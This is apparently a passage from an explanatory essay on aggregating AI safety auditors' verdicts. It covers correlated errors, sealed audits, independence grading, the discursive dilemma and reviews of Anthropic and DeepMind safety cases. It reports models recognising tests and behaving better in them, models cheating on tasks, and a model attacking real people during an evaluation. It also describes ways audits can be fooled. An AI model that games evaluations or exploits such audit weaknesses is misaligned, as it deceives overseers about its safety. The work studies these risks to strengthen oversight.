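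Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studied expert judgement on technological risks, developed another approach, the *classical model*. Experts answer calibration questions whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. For each question, they give a low value that they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Experts gain weight when their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. Experts who do badly on the first measure can get no weight.

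With ten questions, an expert should expect about one answer to fall outside the range. If none does, and the answers split evenly around the middle values, Cooke's calibration score is about 0.55. If six fall outside, three on each side, the score is about 0.002. For calibration, auditors could estimate, for example, how many of 1,000 attacks will get past a model's safeguards. The method assumes that skill at the calibration questions carries over to the question that matters, which is hard to check for dangers that nobody has yet observed.

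### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Sometimes nobody ever learns whether a system was safe. Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed the same kind of problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for medical records where a patient's "true" response may not be available. Applied to auditors, their method starts with a guess about which systems are safe, such as the majority verdicts. It uses the guess to estimate each auditor's error rates, then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each system is to be safe. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

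This can work because accurate auditors agree more often than chance would predict. On the running panel, each auditor clears 83% of systems. If their verdicts were unrelated, two auditors would both clear a system 68.9% of the time, but they do so 73.3% of the time. If the auditors err independently, only real differences in safety between the systems can explain the extra agreement. Comparing three or more auditors this way is enough to estimate each one's error rates, provided they do better than guessing.

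The method fails when auditors share errors, because shared errors also produce agreement. Suppose two of three auditors use the same flawed test and always give the same verdict. If one assumes that the auditors err independently, the only error rates that fit the pair's record exactly are zero for both. The method would then measure the third auditor against the flawed test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tried the method on its panel of AI judges, which often made the same mistakes. On one set of questions, the method was right 70.7% of the time, against 72.0% for a simple majority, though on another it did slightly better.

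Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if errors can depend on one another in any way, a panel's verdicts are consistent with any share of unsafe systems from 0% to 100%, because the panel might respond identically to safe and unsafe systems. Outside evidence about the panel's accuracy can narrow this range, even if it only sets minimum levels, but collecting more verdicts cannot.

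Suppose that tests with known answers show that an auditor catches at least 80% of unsafe systems and clears at least 90% of safe ones. If it objects to 17% of all systems, the bounds of Chen and colleagues put the share of unsafe systems between 7.8% and 21.3%. This range is wide but doesn't depend on any assumption about shared errors. A modest number of such tests can therefore be more useful than a long history of agreement.

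### Sealed audits

Tests can also mislead if the system recognises them and behaves better than it would in use. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes to prevent this by hiding the audit among real tasks. Before deployment, the auditor randomly selects some of the coming tasks and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which keeps the list secret and prevents changes to it. Others judge the outcomes afterwards, and the auditor then reveals which tasks were in the sample. While working on a task, the system can't know whether the auditor will examine it.

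In deVadoss's simulations, a system is acceptable if it fails on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the auditor certifies it if it fails at most 11 of 400 tests. A system with a true failure rate of 6% would pass 74% of the time if it recognised every test and cut its failures by 60% during tests. In a sealed audit, it would pass 0.2% of the time. These numbers are synthetic, and deVadoss did not test any language model or deployed system.

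The same sample can also be used to score an auditor who has stated how often the system fails. For each sampled task, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated rate and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. On average, an auditor who states the true rate gets the smallest penalty. In the simulated example, an auditor deceived by the system's test behaviour would state 2.4% instead of 6%. About one time in 20, the deceived auditor would still score better on 400 tasks than an auditor who stated 6%, so a single sealed audit doesn't reliably separate a good auditor from a bad one.

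A sealed audit needs an independent party to judge the outcomes, because a developer who controlled that step could corrupt the result. It also needs the system to be in use already, so it fits a limited release better than a decision about the first deployment. A sample of 400 tasks will almost certainly miss a catastrophe that happens once in a million tasks.

### Choosing between reviewers

Choosing the better of two auditors takes less evidence than measuring how accurate either one is. If both give the same verdict on a system, the truth about that system can't change which of them is more accurate. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, use this fact to reduce the number of answers that somebody has to check. After each check, they work out how far ahead each rival could still finish if every unchecked answer turned out in its favour. They stop once no rival could beat the leading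 choice by more than a set margin.

In Bui and Mai's main study, four language models reviewed one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. For each model, they chose whether to keep its answers or use one of three reviewers' versions. On a set of 700 questions, they needed 223 verified answers on average to certify that a choice was within one percentage point of the best, compared with 599 when checking in random order. The guarantee covers only those 700 questions, but they also tested their choices on 1,000 new ones.

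Results on the new questions showed that answering well and reviewing well are different skills. Two models each answered 803 of the 1,000 correctly when working alone. When they reviewed a third model's answers, the first finished with 762 correct and the second with 813. They corrected similar numbers of mistakes, 98 and 93, but the first also made 122 correct answers wrong, compared with 66 for the second. Choosing reviewers by their own accuracy led to final answers 2.9 points less accurate than those from Bui and Mai's method. A laboratory that builds excellent models is therefore not necessarily an excellent auditor of other laboratories' models.

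The more accurate of two reviewers may still be inaccurate. Bui and Mai also compared two ways of producing 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods disagreed about only five reports, and checking those five proved that they were correct equally often. When Bui and Mai checked all 48, each method was correct only eight times, because both usually made the same mistake. A regulator that checked only disagreements could rank its auditors correctly and never discover that they had all cleared dangerous systems.

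### How much a short record can show

Error rates estimated from a few cases are very uncertain. Suppose an auditor has judged ten systems known to be unsafe and cleared two of them. The estimated rate of clearing unsafe systems is 20%, as on the running panel, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 56%. If the auditor has also cleared nine of ten safe systems, the interval for clearing safe systems runs from 55% to 99.7%. Combining the least favourable ends of the two intervals, and then the most favourable, shows that a clearance might multiply the odds of safety by anything from 1 to 40. With 100 systems of each kind and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 2.8 and 7.5.

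An auditor who has caught all five planted faults could still have a false clearance rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 20% takes 14 faults without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Using the observed rate of zero would treat the auditor's next clearance as conclusive. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, which turns zero misses out of five into one out of seven, or 14%.

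Some decisions can tolerate this uncertainty. On the running panel, three clearances and the developer's approval are enough to deploy if each clearance multiplies the odds that the system is safe by at least 2.15. An auditor who clears 90% of safe systems meets that condition if it clears fewer than 42% of unsafe ones. Clearing 20 of 100 unsafe systems in testing is enough evidence that an auditor's rate is below 42%, while clearing two of ten is too small a sample to show it.

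The decision is much more sensitive to the developer's error rate when all three auditors approve and the developer objects. The panel refuses such a system because the developer rejects only 1% of safe systems, which makes its objection very informative. If the developer rejected 2% of safe systems, the chance that this one was unsafe would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%, and the system would qualify. Telling those two rates apart would take a record of hundreds of safe systems, more than a frontier developer is likely to have, so it would be quicker to ask the developer why it objects.

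## Auditors who make the same mistakes

Even with exact error rates for every auditor, we can't combine their verdicts without knowing whether they miss the same unsafe systems. The calculations for the running panel have mostly assumed that they don't. But the auditors may all rely on the developer's data, use the same AI model to sort their test results, or examine a system that recognises all their tests. Any of these can lead them all to approve the same unsafe system. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

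Software engineers met this problem decades ago. They hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions, assuming the versions would fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this on 27 versions written independently to one specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Other researchers explained that this can happen even when the versions share no code, because some inputs are harder than others and separate teams make mistakes on the same ones.

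### How much a shared error costs

Suppose each of two auditors approves an unsafe system with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Both then miss an unsafe system with probability

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

For the example panel, *p* is 0.2, so this probability rises from 4% when *r* is 0 to 20% when *r* is 1. The second auditor adds nothing when *r* is 1.

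The *effective number of auditors* is how many fully independent auditors would be worth as much as the actual panel. To find it, consider the share of *n* auditors who miss a system. The variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* if they are independent, and 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large if each pair has correlation *r*. The panel is therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent auditors. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand auditors are worth no more than two.

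A *common-cause model* says more about how the auditors fail. With probability *g*, an unsafe system has a danger that all the auditors miss for the same reason. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability *q*. The system then escapes *k* auditors with probability

*g* + (1 − *g*)*q*ᵏ.

The second term shrinks quickly as *k* grows but the first doesn't, so no number of additional auditors brings the probability below *g*.

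If *g* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.111 for the running panel, each auditor still misses 20% of unsafe systems, so testing the auditors one at a time would not reveal their shared mistakes. But all three miss the same unsafe system 10.1% of the time, instead of the 0.8% expected if they were independent. Their misses have a correlation of 0.44, and the three are worth about 1.6 independent auditors.

If the auditors still err independently on safe systems, all three approve a safe one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. After three approvals and the developer's yes, the odds that the system is safe are 9 × (0.729/0.101) × 1.1 ≈ 71. This means a 1.4% probability that it is unsafe, up from 0.11% in the earlier calculation. Unanimous approval no longer meets the 1% limit, so the decision-maker should refuse every system this panel examines. Unanimity would be enough only if *g* were below about 7%.

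After correcting for correlation, the panel's three approvals multiply the odds by 7.2. Using the effective number directly, as if the panel had given 1.6 approvals instead of three, overstates this factor. It would multiply the odds by 4.5 to the power of about 1.6, or 10.9, which would put the risk at 0.9% and lead the decision-maker to accept the system. The effective number measures how much the average verdict varies, but the correct factor depends on how often all the auditors are wrong at once.

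### Blind spots and hard cases

Auditors can have correlated errors without sharing a blind spot. Suppose we rank unsafe systems from the easiest to recognise to the hardest, on a scale *u* from 0 to 1, and each auditor misses a system at position *u* with probability *u*⁴. The auditors err independently on each system, but they all find the same systems difficult. Each misses 20% of unsafe systems overall, and any two have the same correlation of 0.44 as before. However, the probability that *k* auditors all miss an unsafe system is now 1/(4*k* + 1), which keeps falling as *k* grows.

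| Auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot | All miss, if some systems are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | 2.4% |

With three approvals and the developer's yes, the risk in the last column is 1.05%, so the system narrowly fails. A fourth auditor's approval would reduce the risk to 0.9%, and the system would qualify. With a shared blind spot, the fourth approval would instead raise the risk slightly, to 1.5%, because safe systems are approved unanimously less often as the panel grows, while systems in the blind spot always are.

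Whether to hire a fourth auditor therefore depends on which model is right, and comparing auditors in pairs can't show that. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that a floor calculated from pairwise correlations is only the largest one the data allow, and that the real floor could be zero. Measuring the real floor requires larger panels and many planted faults. With 100 faults, three auditors would all miss about ten under one model and eight under the other, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. With nine auditors, those numbers would be about ten and three.

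### Counting the self-assessment twice

An auditor who relies on the developer's report may repeat the developer's mistake. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, relied mainly on scores and answers Anthropic supplied. Transluce's staff can read OpenAI's safety case. If the other organisations working inside OpenAI read it too, their verdicts will share a source.

If the developer's assessment has already influenced the auditors' verdicts, counting the developer's yes as a separate approval counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the blind spot shared by the auditors in the running example comes from the developer. In a tenth of unsafe systems, the developer overlooks the danger, says yes, and gives the auditors a report that omits it. After three auditors clear a system, the chance that it is unsafe is 1.5%, and the developer's yes leaves it at 1.5%. A decision-maker who treated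 all four approvals as independent would put the risk at 0.11%, about a fourteenth of the true figure.

The amount of double counting depends on what the auditor takes from the developer. An auditor who reads the raw test transcripts can reach a different conclusion, although the developer still chose which tests to run. An auditor who relies on a summary score also inherits any mistakes in the scoring. If the auditor accepts the developer's argument that a certain danger needs no testing, the decision-maker learns nothing new about that danger from the auditor's approval.

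### AI judges that err alike

Auditors who collect their own evidence may still use the same tool to interpret it. An auditor with thousands of transcripts may use a language model to pick out the suspicious ones. If two auditors use the same model and it doesn't flag some form of sabotage, both will miss it.

Choosing auditor models from different companies only partly prevents them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. For 349 models tested on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when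 they came from different companies. Using more accurate auditors may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the proportion they share.

Some of this agreement may come from bad answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the official answer was mistaken or more than one answer was correct. The answer key was usually right, so this explains only a few extreme cases, but it is a good reason to check the key before blaming the judges.

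*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how many independent judges a panel of nine AI models was worth. The models, which came from seven companies, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the paper treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6.

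All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. With independent errors, it would have been right on about 94%.

Some obvious remedies failed. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult pairs. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges, the two judges came from different companies.

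People also disagree on many of these questions, so the majority answer isn't always a reliable standard. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. A comparable estimate for panels of people, which assumes that the people were interchangeable, was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions. These tests show that using models from several companies isn't enough to establish independence, but none of them involved auditing an AI system, where the correlation might be higher or lower.

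Copies make the problem worse, because adding another AI judge costs little. Suppose two of the three auditors in the running example use the same AI judge and report its verdict. Under majority voting, that judge decides every case, and the panel clears 20% of unsafe systems instead of 10.4%. Under unanimity, it clears 4% instead of 0.8%. Someone who wanted a certain result could even enter five copies of a favourable judge under different names. A rule that counts every vote equally cannot prevent this, so the decision-maker has to know which model produced each verdict and count all copies of a model as one vote.

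Adding a different model can also make the majority less accurate if its errors overlap with those of the others. For six of the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, removing that judge alone made the majority more accurate.

### Systems that recognise their tests

An AI system can itself cause its auditors to make the same mistake. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave differently in tests than in use. If the system recognises every auditor's tests and behaves better in them, all the auditors will be misled, even if they have different staff, tools and judges.

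More tests of the same kind don't solve this, because they only make a misleading estimate more precise. In deVadoss's model, a system that really fails on a share *p* of tasks, recognises a share *d* of the tests and reduces its failures on those by a fraction *e* has a measured failure rate of *p*(1 − *de*). The system in the earlier simulations really failed on 6% of tasks, but it would appear to meet the 5% limit even if it recognised only half the tests, because its measured failure rate would be 4.2%.

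The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models before release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

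Evaluation awareness already limits what UK AISI can conclude from good results. In one set of tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to nearly the American level.

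Knowing about a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models in similar real use and in OpenAI's safety tests, which involved long tasks where the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them in the opposite direction.

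peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from a single sentence, in a quick experiment that the author calls very tentative. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, since the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

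A model's false belief about a test can also be dangerous. During one of UK AISI's security evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

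Evaluation awareness can therefore produce false blocks as well as false clearances. If every auditor's test misleads a safe model about what the test is for, the auditors may all object to the model for the same bad reason. The decision-maker in the running example still worries more about good results, because they fear false clearances far more than false blocks.

### Grading independence

Auditors usually describe themselves simply as independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose instead to grade each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 in three respects:

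| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The audited system or its operators | Another team in the same reporting line | A separate organisation paid by the audited party | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access |
| Shared components | Same model, tools and hosting | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data |
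| Evidence | The system's own account | Logs that the provider controls | Signed records that an outsider has witnessed | Records made in protected hardware, so that even the provider can't invent them |

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade, arguing that someone who wants an undeserved approval needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 for control but 0 overall if it used the audited system's own model and relied on the system's account of itself. They cap the grade for shared components at 1 when a company doesn't disclose its components.

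They also calculate what share of the faults missed by the audited system each kind of audit would find and report. An internal team using the provider's logs and a second AI agent from the same model family would report 5.9% of the faults in two of four classes and none in the other two. An outside firm using the same model family with better records would report at least 8.9% in every class. An internal team with different components and the best records would report at least 51.6%, which suggests that separate tools can matter more than a separate employer.

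These figures come from a model with assumed parameters, not from observed audits. To get the 5.9%, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that each reviewer misses 10% of faults, that 90% of the second agent's misses have a common cause, and that the internal team reports 60% of what the agent finds. Varying the last two assumptions gave results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out the faults that human auditors would find themselves and does not penalize false alarms.

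The lowest grade can be misleading even within this model. The internal team with different components gets an overall grade of 1 because it works for the audited company. Yet it outperforms an audit that scores 2 on all three grades. That audit would report as few as 45.8% of faults in some classes. A decision-maker should therefore look at all three grades and use them to find likely shared errors, not as voting weights.

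### Making errors less alike

An auditor who uses a different method is often more valuable than another good auditor who works like the others. In the running example with a shared blind spot, the chance that the system is unsafe when everyone approves is 1.4%. It falls to 0.3% if one of the three auditors is replaced by someone who has the same error rates but errs independently of the other two. Even if the new auditor missed 40% of unsafe systems, twice as many as the one replaced, the chance would be only 0.6%.

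One auditor could study the model's internal activity, another could attack its safeguards, and a third could check records of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short. Using different methods costs more, requires scarcer skills and may require deeper access to the model. It also makes disagreements harder to interpret, because two methods may have measured different things.

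Conventional software can replace AI judges where a question has a definite answer, such as whether an agent opened a forbidden file. It shares no training data with the system being audited, but it finds only what its programmers thought to look for. People can also check a random sample of transcripts, including some the AI judge labelled harmless, because checking only the suspicious ones would not reveal what the judge missed.

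Auditors can reduce double counting by choosing their own tests and collecting their own transcripts, or by obtaining records that the developer can't alter. They then have to pay to repeat work the developer has already done, and the developer has to give more outsiders access to a valuable model. Keeping better records can also mean keeping more personal data. Even a genuine record may be incomplete. One provider of verification software found that its program had stopped reading 74 web pages exactly at its size limit. A digital signature on such a record would show that nobody had changed it, but not that it covered the whole page.

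Tests that look more like real use make evaluation awareness less of a problem. UK AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and examined whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment. Measuring this helps a decision-maker judge how much to trust a good result. The sealed audits described earlier go further, but only for systems already in use.

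Auditors can also write their verdicts before they see the developer's case. Each would run its own tests and give the decision-maker a provisional verdict. It would then read the developer's argument and the other auditors' findings, and confirm or change its verdict with reasons. The decision-maker could combine the provisional verdicts as separate evidence and use the later ones to correct mistakes. If an auditor changed from no to yes, the decision-maker could use its reasons to judge whether the developer had explained a faulty test or had merely been persuasive.

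This procedure takes longer, and auditors may spend part of their time on dangers that the developer could have ruled out in an hour. They also need some information from the developer to run the system, and may already have read its public claims. The procedure doesn't suit a reviewer whose only task is to assess the developer's report. It also doesn't help when auditors have separately chosen the same AI judge, because their provisional verdicts will already contain that judge's mistakes.

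## Auditors who agree on the answer but not on the reasons

Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). In a verdict published in May 2026, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, so the verdict is hard to count as either a yes or a no.

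That evidence came mainly from a survey, because most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five at first gave a more worrying answer than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

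METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises several objections. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%, which is compatible with almost any level of risk. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers were worrying, and they may have felt more pressure to reassure in a conversation than in a questionnaire. AI could also greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people choose the direction.

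METR rated each of Anthropic's claims separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating R&D, was uncertain whether this was enough to make the risk low, and agreed that the risk was very low. These ratings are consistent because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. METR relied on its own evaluations of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of science.

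METR's verdict was a yes for a regulator deciding in May whether Opus 4.6 could stay on the market. But it would probably have been a no for someone deciding on a first release from Anthropic's report alone, since METR says it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion given only that evidence. The verdict also has an advantage over a simple endorsement, because METR's own tests are less likely to repeat Anthropic's mistakes.

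### What METR accepted about sabotage

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several steps in the argument weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* rates Anthropic's four central claims separately:

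| Anthropic's claim | METR's view | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained with current methods are unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals | Mostly agrees | Such goals could come from stages of training that Anthropic's argument leaves out |
| Alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Only minor ones |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | The model may recognise artificial tests |
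| Limited abilities and existing safeguards make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees | Anthropic did not measure the relevant abilities directly enough |

METR doubted the third claim partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because the alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. Tests that miss minor misbehaviour may also miss something worse. METR itself found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 had, though it checked the two models differently. METR's doubt affects three of the eight routes to sabotage that Anthropic considered, because Anthropic's reasoning about them also relied on the alignment tests.

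METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The value of this evidence depends on how soon an unsafe system would cause a visible incident. In the running example, a system with two approvals, one objection and the developer's yes has a 3.8% chance of being unsafe. If half of all unsafe systems caused a visible incident in their first weeks and safe ones never did, weeks without an incident would reduce that chance to about 2%. If only one unsafe system in 20 did so, the chance would fall only slightly, to just over 3.6%. The second case is closer to what sabotage might look like, since a model that would do serious damage might not act until it had a good opportunity. Nobody has this evidence when deciding on a first release, unless the developer begins with a small one.

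### The discursive dilemma

METR's judgements were consistent with one another. A panel's majority judgements may not be, even when every auditor's are, as in Miller's example of the officer and gentleman. Suppose a system is fit for deployment if and only if its capability tests are sound and its safeguards hold, and three auditors judge it as follows:

| | Are the tests sound? | Do the safeguards hold? | Is the system fit? |
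|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Auditor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Auditor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority of the auditors finds each of the two requirements met, but a majority also calls the system unfit. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general version the *discursive dilemma*.

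If a developer also answers yes to all three questions, the results on the two requirements stay the same, because each already had a majority. The vote on the system's fitness becomes two against two. The system therefore qualifies under the consent rule f(2,2), where the developer's yes needs only one auditor's support, but fails under f(3,3).

Christian List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule of the same general kind does not solve the problem. They require three things of a rule:

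- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of judgements, provided that each person's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- *Anonymity*: swapping people's judgements among them makes no difference.
- *Systematicity*: the panel's judgement on a statement depends only on what the members think of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No rule that meets these conditions always gives complete and consistent results when at least two people judge a set of statements that includes two premises, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negations of all three.

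The table is enough to prove this for three auditors. Exactly two auditors accept each of the statements "the tests are sound", "the safeguards hold" and "the system is unfit", so by anonymity and systematicity the panel must treat the three statements alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself, because a system that meets both requirements is fit. If it rejects them all, it calls the system fit while denying that the system meets either requirement. With an even number of auditors, an equal split on a single statement causes a contradiction, because the statement and its negation then have the same support.

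A panel can avoid contradicting itself by sometimes giving no answer. Suppose it accepts a statement only if more than two thirds of the auditors do. If the panel accepted all three statements above, fewer than a third of the auditors would reject each one. At least one auditor would then accept all three, which no consistent auditor does. The required share rises with the number of requirements. With eight, it is more than eight ninths, so a panel of nine or fewer would have to be unanimous. In the table, no statement has unanimous support, so the panel would give no answer on any of them. That is tolerable if the decision-maker refuses every system without a clear yes, but it gives the developer little idea of what to fix.

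### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Under a *premise-based* procedure, the panel votes on each requirement and deduces the conclusion from the results, so the system in the table qualifies. This violates systematicity, since nobody votes on the conclusion. Under a *conclusion-based* procedure, the panel votes only on whether the system is fit, and the system fails.

Suppose, setting aside the running panel's error rates, that each auditor judges each requirement correctly nine times in ten and that all errors are independent. Nine systems in ten are safe, and each unsafe one fails exactly one requirement, with both equally likely to fail. Voting on the premises then blocks 5.5% of safe systems and clears 2.7% of unsafe ones, while voting on the conclusion blocks 9.5% and clears 2.3%. Voting on the conclusion is therefore better if a false clearance is more than 81 times as bad as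 a false block. The decision-maker in the running example considers it 99 times as bad, and so narrowly prefers voting on the conclusion.

Both procedures discard information that the decision-maker could use. With these error rates, someone who knew only that one auditor had approved and two had objected would put the chance that the system is unsafe at 22%. Someone who saw the whole table would put it at 1.2%, because each requirement has the approval of two of the three auditors. If both objections had concerned the safeguards, the chance would be 33%. So with the same number of approvals, the chance can be close to the 1% limit or far above it, depending on whether the dissenters share a reason.

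This calculation treats an objection as an opinion that may be wrong. But if auditor 2 has a working attack on the safeguards, the other two auditors' confidence in them is very weak evidence that they work, and a majority should not be able to overrule the finding.

Another weakness of premise-based voting is that its result can depend on how somebody divides the argument. Suppose one of three auditors thinks the safeguards fail because the filter on harmful requests is weak, another thinks they fail because nobody would notice misuse, and the third finds neither fault. If the panel votes on whether the safeguards hold, they fail by two to one. If it votes separately on the filter and the monitoring, each passes by two to one. The developer usually writes the safety case, so it could get a weak claim approved by splitting it.

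Auditors can also misreport. In the table, auditor 2 thinks the tests are sound but the system unfit. Auditor 2 could block the system by calling the tests unsound, which would change the majority on that requirement. A vote on the conclusion gives auditor 2 no reason to do this.

A panel that uses the conclusion-based procedure may be unable to explain its verdict. The developer learns that its system failed, even though most auditors found nothing wrong with the tests and most found nothing wrong with the safeguards. The best fix is to have auditors report a finding on each requirement as well as an overall verdict. If the majority findings conflict with the majority verdict, as they do here, the decision-maker can send the disputed requirements back for more testing before accepting either result.

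### Combining findings within a safety case

A real safety case usually contains many more than two claims, and its conclusion does not depend on all of them equally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The claim that the company has considered the right threats looks essential, since overlooking a threat could undermine everything else. Four subclaims give separate grounds, including experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests, for believing that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed. Losing one of these subclaims would weaken the case but not necessarily defeat it.

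Before counting verdicts, the decision-maker should therefore mark which claims the conclusion needs. For each claim, auditors could then report that they found it supported, refuted or short of evidence, or that they did not examine it. An auditor who tested only the safeguards would then not be counted on claims about biological capabilities. If an auditor refutes an essential claim, the argument fails however many auditors support the others. That doesn't prove the system dangerous, but a developer that needs permission should still have to repair or replace the argument before deploying the system. METR's verdict on automated R&D shows that a replacement may exist.

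A case can be too weak even if every essential claim in it is probably true. If there are eight essential claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one is false. To keep that overall chance within 1%, the average chance of each claim being false would have to be about 0.13%.

Letting any auditor refute any essential claim also creates many chances to block a sound case by mistake. Three auditors reviewing eight claims create 24 chances, and if each has an independent 1% probability of a mistaken refutation, 21% of sound cases would fail. A refutation should therefore be something others can check, such as an attack they can repeat or a counterexample they can look up.

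*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and some situational awareness, meaning an understanding of itself and its circumstances. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little contact with the company. They looked for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument, and built three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments against claims the conclusion depended on.

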